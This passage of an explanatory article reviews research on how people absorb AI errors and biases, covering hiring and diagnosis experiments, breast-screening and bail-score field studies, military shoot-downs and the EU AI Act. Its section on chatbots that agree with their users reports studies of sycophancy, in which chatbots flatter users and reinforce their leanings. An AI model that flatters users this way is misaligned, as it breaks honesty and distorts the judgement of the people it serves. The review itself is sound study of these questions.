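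People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they did so up to 90% of the time with the most biased AI, and that people's choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. People also followed the milder preferences of a moderately biased AI.

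This is bias passed from the AI to the person, and the pair ended up with slightly less of it than the AI alone. A pair can also make an error that neither party had on its own. In the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, radiologists sometimes raised an estimate they should have lowered, apparently because they counted shared evidence twice. That error comes from how people combine two estimates, so it can occur even if the AI is unbiased. The hiring bias, however, did not appear when the AI was neutral, which suggests that correcting the AI is the most direct remedy.

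A screener who thinks two candidates are equally good loses little by taking the one the AI prefers. Each choice can look reasonable, and the discrimination becomes visible only across many choices. But this can't fully explain why people follow biased recommendations, because Wilson and colleagues found that some did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The finding matters for ordinary hiring because 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they reject nobody without human review, according to survey data cited by HCAMag.

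Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link race with status. Taking the test could make them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researchers suggest that companies might include such tests in training, but one of them, Aylin Caliskan, says she does not want to put all the responsibility on users.

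In the Brookings commentary *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the same researchers group their result with experiments on emotion and medical diagnosis. But the 90% describes choices people made with the AI's help, whereas Glickman and Sharot measured a change in people's own judgement. People might stop favouring a group as soon as the recommendations stop, and testing this requires having them choose without the AI.

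### When the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with a simple task presented as medical diagnosis. Participants saw made-up tissue samples with cells of two colours and had to say which colour was more common, since this determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. The samples came in six mixtures, ranging from 80% to 20% dark cells. A simulated AI labelled five of the mixtures correctly and always mislabelled the sixth, which was 40% dark and 60% light.

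In an experiment with 199 people, participants could see the right answer on the screen. Those working alone misjudged 6% of the samples that the AI got wrong, while those with the AI misjudged 35%. When the researchers then switched the AI off, its former users still misjudged 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for people who had never had it.

In a further experiment with 197 people, participants who started with the AI had an error rate of 37% while using it and 33% after it was removed, which was not a significant improvement. Other participants did the task well when they first worked alone, with an error rate of only 7%, but this did not stop their error rate from rising to 37% when the AI was introduced.

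The standard deviations were about as large as the average error rates, so some people copied most of the AI's errors and others very few.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. To test how far the error spread, they included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI put an average of 3.7 out of 5 of these samples in the category that matched its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. A learned rule would explain this better than inattention, because looking harder at an evenly mixed sample does not reveal an answer.

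The unaided phase came immediately after the aided one, so these experiments show that the error pattern lasts for minutes but don't test whether it lasts for months. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 case study in which Kwong and colleagues reported that clinicians' decisions had shifted after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the AI's criteria, but a case study cannot rule out other reasons for the shift.

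### Warning people in advance

In the second 2023 experiment, 58% of the people with AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. Evidently, people can notice that an AI makes mistakes and still repeat them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether it helps to warn people beforehand that the AI may be wrong.

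They used the same task in three experiments. In the first, 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the others, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group who read the warning but never received AI advice. (The figures for the second experiment below average two versions of the task.)

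| Errors on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: no AI | 4% | 6% |

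Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should stress an AI's errors rather than its accuracy. The first experiment gives that advice little support, because the students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct". They did significantly better only than the students who saw no figure, and only in the second half of the AI phase.

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on or after it was turned off. The researchers still see a benefit, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But that does not establish that the warned group did better than the unwarned one.

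Together, the three experiments support warnings more strongly than the third does alone. After the AI was turned off, people who had read about its errors made mistakes 12, 14 and 9 percentage points less often than people who had not. The average difference is about 12 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 6 to 17. A warning of a sentence or two therefore probably reduces how much of the AI's error people keep once it is off, though it does not reliably stop them from following the AI while it is on.

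The warnings had no clear effect on the evenly mixed samples. The experiments also could not test for the main risk of a warning, which is that people reject good advice. Participants hardly ever made mistakes on the samples that the AI labelled correctly, so they did not need its help there. With a harder task and a more useful AI, the same caution could cause more mistakes than it prevents.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

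In all these experiments the AI's bias was the same for every user. A chatbot can instead adapt to each user, because people often reveal their views when they ask a question. The answer may then favour their view, which they may take as evidence that they were right. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. Dohnány et al. use the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for the resulting loop, in which chatbot and user strengthen each other's beliefs.

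Suppose someone is undecided between two explanations but mentions a slight preference for one, and the chatbot gives three arguments for it. If the person thinks each argument would be twice as likely to come up if the explanation were right, their odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89% confidence. But if the chatbot would have found three arguments for whichever explanation the person preferred, the arguments are not evidence for either one, and the person's confidence should stay at 50%.

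Batista and Griffiths tested this kind of confirmation in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). About 500 participants tried to discover a hidden rule, and the researchers measured how many found it and how their confidence changed. The conditions included feedback that confirmed a participant's idea of the rule, feedback that went against it, and replies from an ordinary GPT chatbot. Economists Conlon and Schwardmann cite the work as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias.

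In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people view their own conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read about a personal dilemma and then a reply that either took their side or reflected what most people thought. In another, participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot over eight rounds. The agreeable replies made people less inclined to accept responsibility, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health.

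However, the comparison was with a chatbot that did not take the user's side. It shows that a chatbot's agreement makes a difference, but not whether people would have judged themselves more fairly without a chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that missing comparison. Their 1,510 US participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give away. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either a normal one or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

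The normal chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, these choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to the normal chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen.

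Sycophancy had an effect. The more agreeable chatbot, 77% of whose considerations were supportive, left the gap almost unchanged. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore be worse than a franker one but no worse than no chatbot at all, which would reconcile this result with that of Cheng and colleagues.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn to expect some flattery and discount it, while still taking in the facts and objections the chatbot raises. The person with three supporting arguments ought to do the same. Such learning would also explain why people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less.

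People can become more confident in a choice without changing it, so confidence has to be considered separately. After talking to the normal chatbot, participants were more confident that they had made the best decision. This had some justification on tasks with a correct answer, where their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. There was no detectable increase in their confidence that the right choice lay on the side they had first leaned towards.

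Results in politics may be similar. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found no effect of standard chatbots on attitudes to four divisive issues, although explicitly agreeable or disagreeable versions sometimes had an effect. Batista and Griffiths cite the same work as evidence that sycophantic models make people more confident.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that ordinary chatbots are unlikely to push people to extremes in everyday decisions, but three minutes on an unfamiliar investment problem is a mild test. Someone who returns to a chatbot for weeks with a belief they care about has more chances to receive support for it and more reason to welcome that support. The results don't show what happens in such long exchanges.

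### Learning from accurate advice

The process that spreads an AI's bias can also spread its accuracy. In the experiment with moving dots, people also worked with an algorithm that was always right. The average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, significantly more than with an algorithm whose errors were random. Among 50 people who used only the accurate algorithm, and used it for longer, the error fell by 3.6 points, and the improvement grew from block to block. People were less aware of the biased algorithm's influence. They felt that the accurate one had influenced them more, although Glickman and Sharot found the two effects equally large.

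Good advice can also correct people's existing errors. In the experiment on dengue and colds, advice from the tool with balanced training data helped participants distinguish common diseases from rare ones. Von Felten therefore uses the term "compound human-AI bias" to also include biases that reduce each other.

No real adviser can match an algorithm that is always right. The simulated AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments was right 75% to 83% of the time, depending on the experiment, and people still learned the one mistake it made consistently. Developers would need to check an AI's accuracy on each kind of case before staff use it every day, because a good average can hide an error that users will learn.

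## Field data and accidents

Systems in everyday use can provide results from hundreds of thousands of real decisions. Breast screening and criminal courts have some of the most useful records, because some of the outcomes later become known. A cancer that readers missed may cause symptoms within a year or two, and police may rearrest a defendant whom a judge released. But nobody plants errors in these systems, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell whether a mistake came from the person, the AI or the way they worked together.

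### Breast screening

Computer-aided detection is an older technology that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists in the country used it on 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. A study covering 1998 to 2002 found that it made radiologists less accurate overall, and another from 2011 found that they recalled more healthy women without catching more cancers.

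*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that in a later study of 323,973 women, readers caught 85.3% of cancers with the software's marks and 87.3% without them. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with the marks and 91.4% without them. Readers may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, but differences between the clinics that used the marks and those that did not could also explain the results. Without figures for the software alone, nobody can separate its errors from those the readers and software made together.

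Modern AI has done better. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, an observational study at 12 German sites. The Danish figures, from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, compare screening before and after the programme introduced AI.

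| | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Women recalled for more tests, without and with AI | Radiologists' reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.0% and 2.2% (interim) | Down 44% |
| PRAIM | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.8% and 3.7% | Not compared |
| Denmark | 7.0 and 8.2 | Down about 20.5% | Down 33.5% |

An AI can help radiologists catch some cancers and lead them to miss others, so finding more cancers does not rule out automation bias. The closest thing to a count of the misses is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whom radiologists had cleared. In MASAI, interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of all cancers that screening caught was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, which was statistically significant. If the AI did make radiologists less watchful,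 its benefits outweighed the harm.

MASAI can't show whether that happened, because it changed several things at once. The AI sent about 90% of examinations to one radiologist instead of two and supported the radiologists' decisions. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone or a single radiologist read without it. The trial's workload figure counts readings rather than the time they took, so it doesn't measure time pressure either.

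Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a form of parallel checking. Radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

### Sixteen seconds per mammogram

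PRAIM gives a closer view of how radiologists responded to the AI. Employees of Vara, which makes the system, co-wrote the study. The software tagged more than half of examinations as "normal" before the radiologist opened them, so radiologists saw this reassuring advice before making their own judgment. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed no advice until the radiologist had judged the examination. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, it then showed an alert and marked the suspicious region.

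They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, a little under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the rejected alerts may also have marked cancers, but it will take two or three years of follow-up to find out.

Omission errors would occur on examinations the AI tagged "normal". Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on those that triggered an alert. But tagged examinations are also easier, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings without the AI. The figures therefore don't show how much time the tag itself saved, or whether the radiologists were under time pressure.

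The software also tagged examinations in the comparison group without showing the tags to the radiologists. This makes it possible to compare how radiologists treated tagged examinations with and without seeing the tag:

| Examinations that the AI tagged as normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a group of radiologists for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
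| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the comparison group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Too much trust in the tag could have caused it, but radiologists using the AI sent tagged examinations for discussion just as often and recalled slightly more women. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the tag caused all 16 missing cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted alerts.

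It is also unclear how much radiologists add by checking what the AI has cleared. In the AI group, this check led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about 7 across the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the cleared examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the comparison group's, almost the same as the 17.6% they observed. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, instead of 2.5% lower.

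*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study for the NHS, tested Google's AI system alone on past mammograms. Counting cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, the system caught 54.1% and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%. The researchers only simulated its use as a second reader, so the study doesn't show what people would do with its advice.

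### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. According to the review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas that use factors such as age and past convictions, not from machine learning. The review finds that the scores have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

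Judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time", according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in the state.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, come closest to comparing a judge alone, a score alone and a judge who sees the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a score and its recommendation before setting bail. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge could demand cash or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

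If the judge demands cash, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose two groups of 100 people contain the same unknown number who would behave well on a signature bond. Of those who would behave well, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 in the group without scores and 57 in the group with scores. Seeing the scores therefore led the judge to demand cash from three more people who would have behaved well, whatever the unknown number is.

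The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crimes, mainly because they called for cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. The judge probably avoided some of these errors by ignoring much of the advice.

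In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a less flattering conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

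About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than random when they overrode it. On average, missed court dates and new arrests were 2.4 percentage points more common than they would have been under the algorithm, a 15% increase. The best 10% of judges outperformed it, apparently by using relevant facts the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. In Guo and colleagues' terms, much of the problem was discrimination loss, because the judges overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases.

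The two studies seem to disagree about whether judges or scores are better because they made different comparisons. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge demanded it in 25%. A tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend too much detention. Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate tests only the ranking.

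### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can influence judges even when it gives them no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where officials described cases to judges by phone and the judges decided within a few minutes. Officials could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law made no money bail the recommendation for low and moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

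For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation increased decisions not to require money by 30% to 40%. Albright's estimate allows for the law's other change, which required judges to consider the risk level. They had already been using it in about 80% of cases.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. This differs from automation bias because the judge may consider the case carefully and still prefer the choice that is safer for their career. Similarly, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Laboratory participants have no career to protect, so experiments may miss this reason for relying on an AI.

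Judges can also depart from a risk score because they have aims besides predicting reoffending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied sentencing in Virginia. Nonviolent offenders whose scores just qualified them for a recommendation to avoid prison or jail received sentences about 23% shorter than those who just failed to qualify. Yet fewer than half of those with this recommendation avoided prison or jail. Judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending but whom courts traditionally consider less to blame. Someone who counted only prediction errors would treat this leniency as a mistake.

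The Virginia judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which suggests that familiarity does not always increase reliance. But the scores had not clearly reduced reoffending, so the judges may have found them unhelpful.

The main field studies differ in which comparisons they allow:

| Study | People with and without the advice | AI alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised, but the number of readers also changed | No | Counted readings |
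| PRAIM | Yes, but radiologists chose when to use AI | AI's tags known in both groups | Timed readings with AI only |
| Dane County | Yes, randomised | Estimated within limits | Not measured |
| Mid-Atlantic city | No | Estimated | Hearings usually under five minutes |
| Kentucky | Risk level with and without a recommendation | No | Phone decisions of a few minutes |
| Virginia | Before and after the score arrived | Simulated | Not measured |

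None of these studies varied how much time people had. Hearings in the mid-Atlantic city were normally short and phone decisions in Kentucky were normally quick, but neither study had slower ones for comparison, so they cannot show how haste affected reliance.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, read their transponder codes and recorded these signals on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew had reported.

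| | What the system recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | Normal for an airliner | That of a fighter jet |
| Transponder | Civilian code throughout | A military code as well |

The recorded flight path comes from Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, and the misreadings come from Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The mistake seems to have started with the military code. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator attributed the code to the airliner, but it belonged to an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left. A sailor then checked the civilian flight schedule and missed Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

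The crew now expected an Iranian F-14. The official U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), used the term "scenario fulfillment" for how crew members unconsciously fitted the data to this expectation. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out, so they had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. Under stress, a person who expects an attack may misread such a number or never make the comparison.

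A secondary account reposted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives another possible reason for the error. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he received correctly described the jet, not the airliner. If that is right, the reused number was misleading, and the crew's expectations explain less of the error.

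The airliner took off at 10:17, and the ship fired about seven minutes later. The inquiry found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame*, another American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. That ship was not in the gunfight, so its crew was under less stress and had less reason to expect an attack.

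The crew of the USS Vincennes misread largely correct data from the Aegis system, which had not identified the aircraft as an F-14. The error is closer to confirmation bias than to automation bias, though people often cite it as an example of excessive trust in automation.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

The automation itself was wrong when American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft's transponder did not answer the battery's query, probably because of a fault.

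The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture. The Ministry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

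On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This arrangement suited a heavy missile attack better than a war in which most of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

The number of friendly aircraft matters because of base rates. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile and misclassifies one aircraft in 500 as a missile. It will report two false missiles for every real one. An operator who knew only that the system classified 99.8% of aircraft correctly would trust each warning far too much.

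### Recent cases

The 16-second readings in PRAIM are among the few recent cases where researchers timed people checking an AI's output. In policing, the best evidence is about missing checks rather than short ones. *Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 investigation by The Washington Post, found that 15 US police departments had arrested people after facial recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". These findings come from police and court records and don't show how long officers considered a match.

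In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a student outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI camera system mistook his crisp packet for a gun. According to the principal's letter, which the BBC and other news organisations reported, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal nevertheless contacted the school's police officer, who called for support, so the staff's correct decision did not stop the police response.

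The best-known allegation about military targeting comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine targets independently. No public official investigation has determined which account is right.

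### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators can reconstruct a decision in great detail, and they study people who were in real danger, but they lack a comparison group. If operators trusted the system in nine out of ten mistaken shoot-downs and also in nine out of ten successful engagements, their trust would not explain why some engagements went wrong. The ship near the Vincennes is a useful comparison, but it is only one ship, in a different situation.

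Investigators also know the outcome. A climbing aircraft on a civilian route looks obviously harmless to someone who knows it was an airliner, but the crew had to pick out the climb and the route from many other facts during a gunfight. Hindsight can make a missed clue look more obvious than it was, and it encourages investigators to settle on one cause when several were necessary.

Accident reports may leave out operators who doubted a warning and so didn't fire on a friendly aircraft, as well as the many cases where following the system prevented an attack. The reports therefore can't show how often people fail to catch an AI's errors, or whether removing the AI would have made the outcome better.

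### The EU's awareness requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

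These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including several in policing and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Awareness of bias alone is unlikely to prevent it. Wrong recommendations lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training, and Vicente and Matute's warnings did not reliably stop people from following a faulty AI. Such warnings also address only over-reliance. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so warning them against over-reliance could have made their decisions worse.

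For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. A second person adds a real check only if they look for evidence beyond the match itself, because otherwise the same resemblance can mislead both of them.
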